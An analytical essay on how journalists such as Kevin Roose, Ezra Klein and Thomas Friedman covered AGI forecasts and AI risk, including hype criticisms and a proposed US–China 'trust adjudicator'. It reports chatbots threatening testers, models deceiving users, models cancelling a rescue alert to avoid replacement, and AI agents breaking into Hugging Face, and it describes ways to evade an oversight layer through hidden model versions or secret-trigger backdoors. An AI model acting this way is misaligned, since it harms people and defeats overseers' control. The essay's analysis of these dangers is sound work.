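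A single conversation with a persistent reporter would be thin evidence, but other testers also saw unwanted behaviour from Sydney, and some reported that the chatbot had threatened them for trying to break its rules. Roose's prompting therefore can't explain everything that went wrong. Hubinger, later the source of the "more than 10%" estimate, collected many of the clearest examples, and Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a selection in his newsletter *AI #1* (2023). Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Microsoft and OpenAI were rushing to reassure the public.

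Soares still cites the episode. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that when a chatbot threatens a reporter with blackmail, its makers have no faulty line of code to correct. Roose's column describes a declaration of love rather than blackmail, but Soares's point applies to both. The remedies available to Microsoft, a filter and perhaps shorter conversations, would hide the behaviour without explaining it.

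Roose's conclusion was more modest than the headline suggests. He wrote that Sydney was not sentient and was only guessing at suitable answers. But he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with chatbots. He now worried that chatbots would learn to influence their users, sometimes persuading them to do harm, and might eventually carry out dangerous acts themselves. The first fear does not depend on the machine having desires, since a program without them could still influence a lonely person. The second was a guess about future systems that the conversation could not test.

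### The people he was talking to

Roose started *Hard Fork*, a Times podcast, with the journalist Casey Newton in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They soon decided to focus on AI. In *Leaving The Times*, the farewell he posted in June 2026, Roose counts two interviews with Sam Altman, two with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and three with Demis Hassabis.

In September 2026 Roose told NPR (*'Machine Gods' explores the latest developments in the world of AI*, 2026) that the people with the most exposure to the technology were in some sense the most concerned. He said that he and Newton had seen nothing like it in earlier waves of technology, and that nobody at Facebook had gone around saying how terrified they were of what they were building. He also rejected conspiracy theories about the timing of that month's warnings, because the same people had been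 giving them for years.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger that September to sell products, but it is weaker evidence that the danger is real. Insiders see new models before the public does, but many of them were worried before there was much to see, so their fear can't simply be a response to what they found inside. A company that advertises its concern for safety will also attract applicants who are already worried.

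Roose's sources also influence his sense of what is normal. He told CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* in 2026 that he has often found that people privately put the chance of catastrophe much higher than they do in public, because they don't want to look crazy. He has met people so sure that AI will kill everyone that they have taken up smoking or are draining their retirement savings. These stories suggest that published estimates from inside the industry may be too low. They are weaker evidence of what the average AI researcher thinks, since people who are not worried have less reason to confide in a reporter and their views make less interesting stories.

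### The argument of March 2025

Roose had declined to take a side until 14 March 2025, a few weeks before Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*. His column *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready* (Roose, 2025) opened with a series of sentences beginning "I believe". It has also circulated under the headline "Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I."

Roose believed, first, that AI systems had started to surpass humans in several fields, including mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis, and were getting better every day. Second, he expected at least one AI company to claim, "probably in 2026 or 2027" and perhaps even in 2025, that it had created AGI, usually defined as a system that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Third, he expected people to argue over whether it was "real" AGI, and thought the argument would mostly not matter, because humans would be "losing our monopoly on human-level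 intelligence" either way.

Roose believed people should start preparing for AGI now, even if it arrived a decade later than he expected, "in 2036, rather than 2026". In 2022 he had quoted Cotra, an expert who thought AI would probably not transform the economy by 2036. By 2025 he was using 2036 as his example of AGI coming late. Cotra was forecasting an economic effect and Roose a level of ability, so the two forecasts aren't quite comparable, but his view had still changed considerably.

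The first of these beliefs is the easiest to check and matters least to the argument. A system can beat doctors on a set of diagnostic cases and still be unable to do a doctor's job, which includes noticing that a patient is lying, calling a relative, and remembering what happened last month. Getting from "several domains" to "almost all cognitive tasks" requires the improvement to continue and to spread to work that nobody has turned into a test. Sceptics reject that step, and a list of fields in which machines already outperform people can't settle whether they are right.

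The argument about 2036 is stronger because it does not depend on the forecast. It rests on the claim that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. This is plainly right for some measures. A government that trains officials to test AI systems, or protects its power grid against hackers, will have spent its money well whether AGI arrives in 2027, in 2036 or never. Other preparations make sense only if AGI is near. A student who leaves medical school because she expects machines to practise medicine soon will have chosen badly if that takes another twenty years. The argument justifies starting to prepare, but how much people should give up to do so depends heavily on the date.

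A reader could accept all of these beliefs without expecting AI to kill anyone, and might instead expect AGI to be a benefit that arrives too fast for schools and tax systems to adjust.

### Checking the forecast

Roose predicted that a company would claim to have created AGI, so only a company's statement can prove him right. A benchmark score can't, even if the test has "AGI" in its name, because it shows only how a system did on the tasks the test's designers chose. A headline announcing AGI doesn't count either, because it is the newspaper's judgement. An executive who expects AGI in two years is making another forecast, which if anything implies that AGI hasn't arrived.

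The company statements that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) collected that April belong to this last group. OpenAI's chief scientist had set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher. An Anthropic co-founder expected that between 2027 and 2030 people would have to decide whether to let AI improve itself recursively, a step he called "the ultimate risk". Neither man claimed to have built AGI. Under the definition Roose used in 2025, AGI could do almost all human cognitive work, presumably including a researcher's, so OpenAI would have had trouble claiming AGI while an autonomous researcher was still a target, though a company using a looser definition could claim it at any time.

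Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that records AGI predictions, lists Roose's as open. It gives 2026 as the "predicted arrival", but Roose was predicting what companies would say about AGI, and he allowed until the end of 2027, so the forecast cannot be called a miss before then. The site's quotation also joins his sentence about company claims to a later one about 2036, and omits the definition of AGI that followed the first.

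Roose's prediction that an AI company will claim to have built AGI is easy to check, which is to his credit, but the result would be better evidence about marketing than about the technology. AI companies need investors and recruits, and with no agreed test for AGI, any of them could make the claim in a press release, so a claim would do little to vindicate him. The absence of one would not count much against him either, because a company that feared regulators might prefer to keep quiet.

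In October 2026, when CBS News asked whether AI had reached human-level intelligence, Roose replied that it had met his own definition of AGI, a system "at least as intelligent, honest and reliable as a random stranger". His column had defined AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive work that humans can do. The new definition requires less ability, since most strangers can't prove theorems or read an X-ray, but it adds requirements of honesty and reliability.

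They are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview. Roose said that models were getting good at deceiving people and covering their tracks. He had hoped that judgement and virtue would increase along with intelligence, but it increasingly looked as if people faced "very intelligent, charming sociopaths". The systems he describes fail his own test, unless he thinks just as badly of strangers. He said, as he had in 2025, that the definition didn't matter much, but it does matter for judging whether he was right.

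### *The AGI Chronicles*

Farrar, Straus and Giroux published Roose's book on 6 October 2026. It mainly covers the years from 2015 to the present. In March 2025, Roose wrote that humans were losing their monopoly on intelligence. According to Kirkus Reviews (2026), the book describes a period in which that monopoly "ended". The review also quotes his conclusion about AI systems: "we are running out of time to align them with our values".

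Roose wrote the book because he thought the industry's history was disappearing. In *About*, a page introducing the newsletter he kept during the research, he complained that the industry ran on house parties and self-deleting messages, and asked readers to imagine having no contemporary record of the Manhattan Project. According to his website, he conducted more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By default he spoke to people on background and did not attribute what they told him. That probably got him stories nobody would have told on the record, but it makes a book about feuding companies harder to check, because readers often can't tell which side a story came from.

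Much of the story concerns Amodei. A Vietnamese summary, Znews' *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, describes a 26-page memo called "Big Blob of Compute" that he wrote at OpenAI in 2017. In it he argued that machine intelligence depends mainly on the scale of the system. If he was right, a company can reach AGI by buying enough chips, without another breakthrough. Kirkus Reviews describes a related assumption among researchers, that to become very good at predicting the next word, a model would have to develop a rich understanding of the world. The two ideas help explain why people in the industry thought AGI was near when their products still made elementary mistakes. They were looking at how fast the products were improving, and they expected to be able to pay for further improvement.

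By 2020, in the book's account, Amodei had lost faith in OpenAI's leaders. He began meeting colleagues privately to share his complaints, including one about misleading statements on negotiations with Microsoft. These accusations come from one side of a long quarrel. He considered moving to DeepMind until Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked on scaling at OpenAI, suggested that the people who shared their views on safety start a company. They founded Anthropic in early 2021, intending it to do safety research, not sell products. It has since become one of the fastest-growing companies in history.

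When Klein asked AI developers why they kept building AI, many spoke of a duty to the new intelligence. Roose found a different motive in Amodei, whose scientific hero is Leo Szilard. Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, tried to keep the idea secret, and, when that failed, urged the American government to build a bomb before the Nazis did. Amodei likewise thinks the "good guys" have to build advanced AI first.

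Roose declined to say whether he agreed with Amodei, but he told CBS News that the argument was sincere and not a marketing stunt. His reporting puts him in a good position to judge that. The book's chronology also supports him, since Amodei held these views long before Anthropic had anything to sell. Here & Now's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) also notes that the executives have been fighting over the possibility of rogue AI for a decade or more. But sincerity doesn't make the reasoning sound, and the Szilard comparison is awkward for Amodei's argument because Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, and Szilard finished the war petitioning against the use of the American one on Japan.

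### An optimist by San Francisco standards

Roose says he tries not to give a p(doom). When pressed in October 2026, he put it at about 10 per cent, which he said was roughly the median among the AI researchers he knew and made him an optimist in San Francisco. The 2022 survey had the same median, but its question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. CBS News took Roose's figure to mean extinction alone, and on that reading his estimate is the more pessimistic. His estimate is also barely independent of his sources, because he has adopted the middle of their opinions as his own. That is reasonable for a journalist, but it adds nothing to the evidence they already had.

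People who are deeply worried about AI catastrophe do not consider Roose one of them. That month, Zvi Mowshowitz listed him in his newsletter under its regular heading for people who are "Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone".

Roose had become more hopeful as the news got worse. He told CBS News that the subject had frightened him more when hardly anyone took it seriously except "a bunch of weirdos in the Bay Area". With politicians discussing AI safety and people calling for a slowdown, he saw a narrow path to getting the technology under control. His last Times column, the month before, had been similarly hopeful. But he feared that the path might close without anyone noticing. He suggested that the break-in at Hugging Face may have been lucky, because those agents weren't yet clever enough to avoid discovery and the next ones might be.

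By then he had left the Times and become a contributing writer at The Atlantic, and he and Newton had started *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly podcast made with NPR. In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters across the United States approved bans or restrictions on data centres. NPR (2026) then broadcast part of an episode in which the two hosts discussed what the results meant for AI. If Amodei was right that intelligence depends on scale, a shortage of data centres should slow progress whether or not any laboratory agrees to pause. Roose cited an analysis by SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, which found little threat to the computing capacity planned for 2027 because companies had already built much of it. Construction had not yet begun on most of the capacity planned for 2028, so he expected the shortage to start affecting AI companies that year, a year after the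 latest date he had given for one of them to claim AGI.

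## The charge that columnists amplified industry hype

Klein published his interview with Ben Buchanan on 4 March 2025, and Roose's column on AGI followed ten days later. Two of the Times's best-known writers had now told readers that AGI was close and that the country wasn't ready. Several critics thought the newspaper was passing on the AI industry's sales pitch. They objected to the columnists' sources, the term AGI, the way warnings of danger can advertise a product, and technology journalists' closeness to the companies. Critics often make these complaints together, but some are much better supported than others.

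### Max Read's objection

Max Read, a technology critic who publishes the newsletter Read Max, responded in the week of the Buchanan interview, before Roose's column came out. Roose had complained of a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously", which Read saw as a sign of what he called the backlash to the AI backlash. By Read's account, extravagant promises about AI were common in 2023, people became contemptuous when the promised transformation didn't arrive, and prominent writers were now telling them to take AI progress seriously. The writers he named were Klein, Casey Newton (Roose's co-host on Hard Fork), and the election forecaster Nate Silver.

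Read himself thought the models had become much more reliable since 2022, and he used them to clean up transcripts and find words on the tip of his tongue. But he couldn't tell whom the columnists were answering in their new columns. Newton had named the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and then conceded that Marcus doesn't quite say AI is fake. Silver seemed to be replying to two tweets, Klein named nobody, and the careful critics of AI had received no reply.

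In an interview with Columbia Journalism Review on 9 April, Read said the Times had been "a huge driver of this most recent AI hype cycle" and that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American papers were all believers. He wanted one of them to explain why anyone should trust the promises about AI after the ones about cryptocurrency had collapsed.

Klein had tried to do that in *This Changes Everything*, where he argued that AI, unlike crypto, already had uses anyone could inspect. He made the point again when introducing Buchanan: "It's not web3. It's not vaporware." This is a response to people who think AI is a fraud, but Read never held that view.

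### Sources with something to sell

Klein had told his listeners that person after person from AI labs and government was telling him AGI was about to arrive. Read replied that insiders had been privately saying this for years and no longer had much credibility about when AGI would arrive.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, explained why insiders might keep saying that AGI is near. Building very large models requires enormous investment, and the promise of AGI gives investors a reason to keep paying for chips and data centres that current products may not justify. AI Now attributes to AI firms the argument that big advances are "just around the corner", but its footnote for the phrase cites Roose's column. The citation may illustrate Read's complaint, which was roughly that readers can no longer tell a company's pitch from a journalist's writing.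 But it shows only that Roose and the firms made similar claims, which they would also have done if the claims were true.

To confirm the charge, a critic would have to show that the sources' interests distorted what they told the columnists, or that people without those interests would have said something different. AI Now has some evidence for the second. In a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A columnist who had interviewed members of the association at random would have formed a different impression from Klein's.

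The survey doesn't directly contradict Klein's sources, because respondents were asked about a method for reaching AGI rather than the date the sources were predicting. A researcher could think that current methods alone would fail to produce AGI and still expect it by 2028, if she thought the companies would find whatever was missing. Academics have interests too, since the industry's success has drawn money and attention away from rival approaches. Even so, the survey was available in March 2025, and readers who were told that AGI was about to arrive had good reason to want to know about the results.

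Klein did challenge Buchanan. One of Read's own subscribers remarked that Klein had pressed Buchanan hard about why nobody in the Biden administration seemed to have planned for the disruption AGI would bring. The subscriber concluded that the officials had never really believed in it. That is possible, but governments also fail to prepare for pandemics that their own experts expect. Klein asked whether the government had acted on its forecast, but his questions did not test the forecast itself.

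### What the term AGI meant

Buchanan defined AGI for Klein in terms of human cognitive tasks and called this the canonical definition. Read considered it close to a tautology and wanted journalists to stop using the term AGI. He wrote that people used it for anything from a science-fiction apocalypse to a strong new chatbot to the automation of office work, so a reader told that "AGI is coming" could not know which to expect.

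A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft contained one of the few definitions of AGI that anyone could check. According to documents that Read quotes from The Information, a technology news site, the companies had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion. OpenAI's board had "reasonable discretion" to declare that this had happened, and the declaration would allow OpenAI to end its partnership with Microsoft. Read concluded that journalists who treated AGI as real were doing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a considerable favour.

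This argument is a stretch when applied to the contract. No newspaper column could give a system the capability to earn $100 billion, and Microsoft's lawyers would be very unlikely to accept one as evidence. The argument is more plausible when applied to fundraising, where investors' beliefs matter more.

Read's deeper objection was that the term "AGI" makes a gradual process sound like a single event. AI was already changing offices and schools in ways shaped by the people who ran them, and those waiting for AGI to arrive may overlook the decisions being made in the meantime. Roose had partly anticipated this objection when he dismissed arguments over "real" AGI as mostly unimportant. But if the definition doesn't matter, it is hard to see why the forecast should use the term.

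This complaint has the most support of those made that spring, and Roose himself later provided some of the evidence. Critics need only show that a forecaster can change what his forecast means after making it. Roose had done this by October 2026, when he said that AI had met his "random stranger" definition, which differed from the one in his column.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. AI Now argues that warnings about extinction therefore make flawed systems look all-powerful, attract users and investors, and encourage the American government to treat AI as an arms race with China, just as promises of abundance do. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

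The crude version of this theory, that people issue the warnings to make money, fits several of them badly. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for the research organisation METR, and wrote that humanity might not survive the race to build machines much smarter than people. Coxon gave up unvested Anthropic shares. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if governments acted on what he said.

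Coxon's critics have used his unvested Anthropic equity to argue opposite things. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) treats his lack of vested equity as a sign that he had nothing at stake in the company. Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) recounts the popular story, in which he made a sacrifice by leaving two months before his equity vested. The two descriptions are compatible, and neither seems to describe someone trying to raise the value of his holdings.

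The resignations do not refute AI Now, however, because warnings could have the effect it describes even if the people giving them are sincere. Testing its argument would require finding out whether the warnings increased investment or use, which is difficult because both were growing quickly anyway. The political effect is easier to observe, and few companies would pay for advertising that produced it. Within weeks of Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders had cited it in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on the dangers of AI, and he was backing legislation to pause development.

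Some sceptics answer that the largest companies want regulation because they can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals. That may be true of particular rules. But the theory cannot be disproved if its supporters treat rising investment as proof that the warnings were advertising and new regulation as proof that they were a plot against competitors. To make it testable, a critic would need to say in advance which rules a company was seeking and which competitors they would hurt.

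### Friends, fiancés and ticket sales

Read found signs of the industry's social life in the columns. A few months before his AGI column, Roose mentioned that people at parties had twice that month asked him whether he was "feeling the AGI". The phrase later appeared in a headline for the column. Read told Columbia Journalism Review that journalists who talk this way become part of the industry.

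Newton has the closest personal tie to the industry. In the *Ethics policy* of his newsletter, Platformer, he discloses that his boyfriend started work as a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025. Newton says that his boyfriend found the job independently, that Anthropic did not know about the relationship when he applied, and that his boyfriend will not be a source or pass on confidential information. The two share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. They became engaged in February 2026. A shorter disclosure at the top of Newton's column *Sam Altman upstages the critics* reads, "This is a column about AI. My boyfriend works at Anthropic."

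This is an unusually full disclosure of a serious conflict. An engineer at a fast-growing AI company may hold valuable shares, and separate finances matter less once two people plan to marry. But the conflict can't explain Newton's opinions in general, because he published his attack on AI sceptics in December 2024, the month before the job began. Roose didn't share this conflict, although Hard Fork's listeners heard the two together. His own disclosure concerned his employer's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which might make him more critical of the industry.

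Access to executives is a less personal tie to the industry, and disclosure does little to address it. Newton described the first Hard Fork Live in the same newsletter in which he reminded readers of his boyfriend's job. The hosts interviewed Altman on stage before nearly 700 people in a full San Francisco hall. Newton called the discussion spiky, but a programme that sells tickets to hear a chief executive depends on chief executives continuing to accept its invitations.

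Publishers also have ties to AI companies. New York magazine's owner, Vox Media, licenses its articles to OpenAI, and Read told Columbia Journalism Review that he had asked the company to leave out one of his. Lawyers told him that the company could neither do that nor tell him how OpenAI would use his work. He signed because he needed the money. The Atlantic, which Roose joined in 2026, had also made a deal with OpenAI instead of suing.

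To show that any of this affected coverage, a critic would have to compare a journalist's coverage of the company he is close to with his coverage of its rivals, or find a story he declined to pursue. Neither Read nor AI Now tried to do this. They established that the conditions for bias existed, which justifies asking for disclosures and reading them.

### Who counts as an expert

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 revived the argument about sources. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Prospect, she thinks journalists believe industry insiders uncritically, whether they promise paradise or extinction, and label everyone else "sceptics". Prospect's example is an interview on the BBC programme Newsnight, in which the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton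 told her that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable".

Derbyshire could have asked how Hinton would arrive at any such figure. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, so he was well placed to describe how quickly models were improving and what his colleagues said in private. A political scientist or a safety regulator may know more than he does about whether a society would notice a dangerous system and shut it down, since that is a question about institutions. AI Now similarly argues that talk of AGI presents nurses and other workers as people a transformation will happen to, though they know best what their jobs involve.

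Bender's argument is limited because no profession has experience of superintelligence. Adding linguists and nurses to the panel would not produce a reliable probability of extinction, though it would produce better questions and more people willing to say that the number had no method behind it. Klein has a better record of drawing on varied sources than much broadcast news. His February 2023 column drew on a science-fiction writer and an AI ethicist.

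The Wall Street Journal had the exclusive on Coxon's resignation and followed it with a long profile, which the Hindustan Times ran in India as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The media critic Jeff Jarvis complained to the Journal's reporters about it. By Bender's standard the complaint has some basis, because the profile describes a fight between "accelerationists", who think the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, and researchers who want to slow it down, and both camps expect AI to become very powerful. Readers learn a good deal about Coxon's medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and his part in buying hundreds of chicken nuggets for the contestants. The profile also helped his opponents by reporting that he wasn't known at OpenAI for being especially vocal about safety, and that some of the groups promoting his message had funders connected to effective altruism,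 a movement for doing good that has paid for much of the work on AI safety.

### The accusations of coordination

Coxon's account on X had almost no followers, but the thread drew more than 170 million views. Within a day, political opponents of AI regulation were saying that somebody had organised its success. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, set out the timing on the All-In podcast, and *Follow the Power*, by Amuse on X, gives the details. The Journal published its story at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes before Coxon posted. Within 15 minutes of the post, three professional advocates had shared it: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

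Some of these people have financial ties. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy associated with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn had also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) says Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* alleges that effective altruists ran a premeditated campaign and also used the Hugging Face break-in and the open letter that AI laboratory employees signed in July.

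Coxon told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly spread his statements. So he does not claim that the reaction was spontaneous. It is routine to brief a newspaper before an announcement, and AI companies do it whenever they release a product. Shared funding is weak evidence of shared instructions, because donors choose people who already agree with them. Amuse on X, which supports Sacks, admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The Washington Post reported that Coxon's accusers had "little evidence". The blogger Ann Althouse replied that little evidence is still some evidence.

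The best evidence concerns a public relations firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence. The news site Pirate Wires obtained an email in which the firm tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September, the day after his post, and two people told the site that the firm was working with him. That day Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". He answered, "Not at all." He later told the Post that he had not worked with any organisation before posting, and acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

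The statement to the Post may be accurate, since the email is from the day after. The answer to Baier is hard to reconcile with the email, unless the firm was seeking interviews without his agreement. RedState also repeats a claim that DEY. had booked appearances for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If that is right, somebody told the firm about the resignation before it was public. But Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that the firm's clients have included Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of extinction talk, so the firm isn't simply part of the movement.

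Coxon evidently had help, and he seems to have understated it on television. But nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic or a donor planned his resignation. Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, thinks an effective-altruist network orchestrated the publicity but still considers Coxon's fear heartfelt. Townhall concedes that its questions do not disprove Coxon's claims.

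The coordination does matter to a columnist deciding how much weight to give the episode. If a dozen AI safety advocates repeat a warning within half an hour and most of them know one another, the columnist should count it as one widely shared warning rather than a dozen independent conclusions.

### What later events settled

Klein's insistence that AI was not vaporware held up well. By October 2026 he could cite the mathematics and physics results in his column about the button. Read was wrong when he wrote in March 2025 that evidence of a slowdown in AI's progress was growing. He also hoped that wider use would demystify the technology, which is hard to reconcile with the response to Coxon.

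The forecast is still unresolved. Klein's sources expected AGI within two to three years, a period that ends in March 2028. Because AGI is so loosely defined, people may still be arguing after that about whether it has arrived.

None of this shows that the columnists' method was sound. A reporter who asks only an oil company's geologists whether a field holds oil may turn out to be right, but she would have written the same story if the field had been dry. A source should be judged by whether he would have said something different if the facts had been different. AI insiders do poorly on this test, because they were also confident in years when they were wrong. AI Now recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed by its own standards. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan, in the hope of general advances in AI.

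In 2025, Klein and Roose had some evidence of their own from using the products. Klein had asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, for a paper on the American constitutional system and polarised parties. He judged the result at least as good as the median work his own teams could have produced within days. Read noticed that in Klein's example, AI replaced the people who work for him, not Klein himself. Read also cited a warning from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a ten-page report looks authoritative and takes a long time to check.

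## Thomas Friedman and AI risk between the United States and China

Thomas Friedman, the Times's foreign affairs columnist, relied mainly on Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, while Klein and Roose drew their forecasts from many people in the AI industry. Mundie has appeared in Friedman's columns on AI since March 2023, and Friedman calls him his tutor. The two came to believe that the United States and China must control advanced AI jointly while competing over it, much as the Americans and Soviets once limited nuclear weapons.

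### From a GPT-4 demonstration to a Harris endorsement

Friedman published *Our New Promethean Moment* (2023) on 21 March, nine days after Klein's *This Changes Everything*. Mundie, who had early access to GPT-4, was preparing to brief the board of Planet Word, the museum run by Friedman's wife. He asked the model to describe the museum in 400 words, then in 200, in Arabic, in Mandarin, as a Shakespearean sonnet, and as a poem whose lines began with successive letters of the alphabet. GPT-4 produced each version in seconds. In The Irish Times' reprint, *Everything, everywhere is going to change all at once* (2023), Friedman says he could barely sleep that night.

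Friedman wrote that governments had developed nuclear energy and built controls on its spread that worked "not perfectly but not bad". Private companies were developing AI for profit, he argued, and nobody had built similar controls for them. He proposed "complex adaptive coalitions" of businesses, governments, educators, moral philosophers and competing superpowers, but did not name China.

Jacobin's *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman* (2023) mocked the column as a perfect example of his habit of announcing vast, vaguely defined changes. The complaint fits his remedy, a coalition of nearly everyone, which would need rules about who may join and what happens to members who break their promises. He offered none. But with the nuclear comparison he identified a real problem, the private ownership of a dangerous technology, and he kept returning to it.

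In May 2023, Friedman compared AI and climate change to Pandora's boxes that humanity was opening at once, in *We Are Opening the Lids on Two Giant Pandora's Boxes*. In October 2024, he wrote in *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I.* that AGI would probably emerge within four years. He argued that humans had become godlike without agreeing on any Ten Commandments. He endorsed Kamala Harris partly because of her background in law enforcement, her connections in Silicon Valley and her work on AI as vice-president.

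Harris lost a week later, and Friedman turned to Donald Trump. That December, in *What I Learned Most From My Trip to China* (2024), he praised Trump's invitation to China's president, Xi Jinping, to attend the inauguration. He wrote that the two countries suddenly had much more to discuss than trade and Taiwan, but were like "two elephants looking at each other through a straw". *I Just Saw the Future. It Was Not in America* (April 2025) described a new research centre in Shanghai about the size of 225 football fields. If China was as strong in technology as he now believed, no American president could set the rules for AI alone.

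### Why rivals would cooperate

Friedman set out his full argument in September 2025, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*. He predicted that AI would leave the two countries "no choice" but to cooperate more deeply than they ever had.

Friedman begins by imagining that the best artificial hip in the world is Chinese, and that its AI constantly collects data about its owner's body. He would not have it put in unless the United States and China had agreed on the ethical rules built into such devices. In 2020 Trump demanded that TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app because it collected so much information about Americans. Friedman argues that once AI is in every product, every product will arouse the same suspicion. He had told economists in Beijing about a nightmare in which, by 2030, America could sell China only soybeans and China could sell America only soy sauce.

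Friedman also thought AI would help thieves, hackers and terrorists destabilise both countries long before the two fought a war. He compared the result to everyone owning a "nuclear bazooka", and discussed the image with an editor in *Tom Friedman's A.I. Nightmare*, an episode of the Times's opinion podcast.

Mundie also regards superintelligent AI as a new species that may not share human values. As evidence, Friedman quotes a Bloomberg article about an experiment by researchers working with Anthropic. The researchers told leading AI models that an executive was about to replace them, and then that he was lying unconscious in a server room, in lethal conditions, and that an alert had gone out to rescuers. More than half of the models canceled the alert, although their instructions were to cancel only false alarms.

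Friedman concluded that models are getting better at scheming against people. A single test can't show a trend, and this one used an invented emergency. But the models broke an explicit instruction and cited avoiding replacement as a reason, which is better evidence of misalignment than anything Sydney wrote to Roose.

The case for a shared interest is strongest for crime, because a tool that lets a gang attack American banks will also work on Chinese ones. It is weaker for trade, because governments have an alternative, which Friedman himself describes, in which each bloc builds its own closed AI systems and accepts slower innovation. Plenty of nationalists in both capitals would accept that tradeoff. The two governments share an interest in stopping rogue machines only if both believe in the danger.

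### The trust adjudicator

Mundie argues that only AI can regulate AI, because human institutions are too slow. Friedman writes that asking them to govern a fleet of autonomous drones would be like asking a dog to regulate the New York Stock Exchange. Mundie therefore wants every AI system in the joint scheme to contain a "trust adjudicator", an independent layer of software that would examine each action before the system carries it out, whether a person ordered the action or the system decided on it.

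The adjudicator would first apply the laws of the country where the AI product was operating, so neither country would have to adopt the other's laws. For example, a Chinese-made controller in an American power station should refuse an order from Beijing to cut the power, because sabotage is illegal in the United States. Where no written law applied, the adjudicator would use widely shared principles such as honesty and respect for life. Mundie calls these *doxa*, a Greek word for common belief.

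Mundie and some colleagues had tried to teach a language model basic moral reasoning by training it on 200 fables from two countries. He told Friedman that this small experiment showed promise, but the column gives no results. The models that cancelled the rescue alert had presumably been trained on many fables too, so such training may not be enough to prevent that behavior.

An adjudicator has to foresee what an action will cause, so it may need to be nearly as capable as the system it supervises. Its makers would then face the alignment problem again. They might avoid this if judging is much easier than acting, as recognising a burglary is easier than planning one. But an AI system could do harm through a long series of innocent-looking steps, and an adjudicator that checked them one at a time would approve them all.

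Mundie proposed negotiating the scheme through three working groups modelled on the American–Soviet arms talks. One would develop the technology, another would draft laws and regulations, and a third would recruit other countries. Members would refuse to trade or connect their AI systems with anyone who didn't comply.

That threat depends on outsiders having no alternative. According to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is headquartered in China and does not include the United States. A country that disliked the joint rules could seek better terms from either power unless both enforced the rules.

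### Verification and cheating

Friedman doesn't say who would do the inspecting, whether American engineers could open a Chinese system to see if its adjudicator was running, or whether Beijing would accept their findings. The nuclear comparison weakens his case on this point. American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, and later treaties let inspectors onto the bases, but an AI model is a file that a government can copy and keep anywhere.

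The simplest way for a state to cheat would be to keep two versions of a model. It could export cars and artificial hips with a genuine adjudicator inside and secretly give its army the same model without one. A trade ban would be a poor deterrent because the secret version would never be for sale, just as the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not.

If the adjudicator checks actions against national law first, a government could also cheat without changing the software, by passing a law that permits what it wants its AI to do at home. Or its engineers could train the adjudicator to approve forbidden actions whenever it receives a secret signal. Testers who didn't know the signal would probably find nothing wrong.

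Private users could also remove the adjudicator. Some Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so that anyone can download and alter them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, intends to keep publishing its weights.

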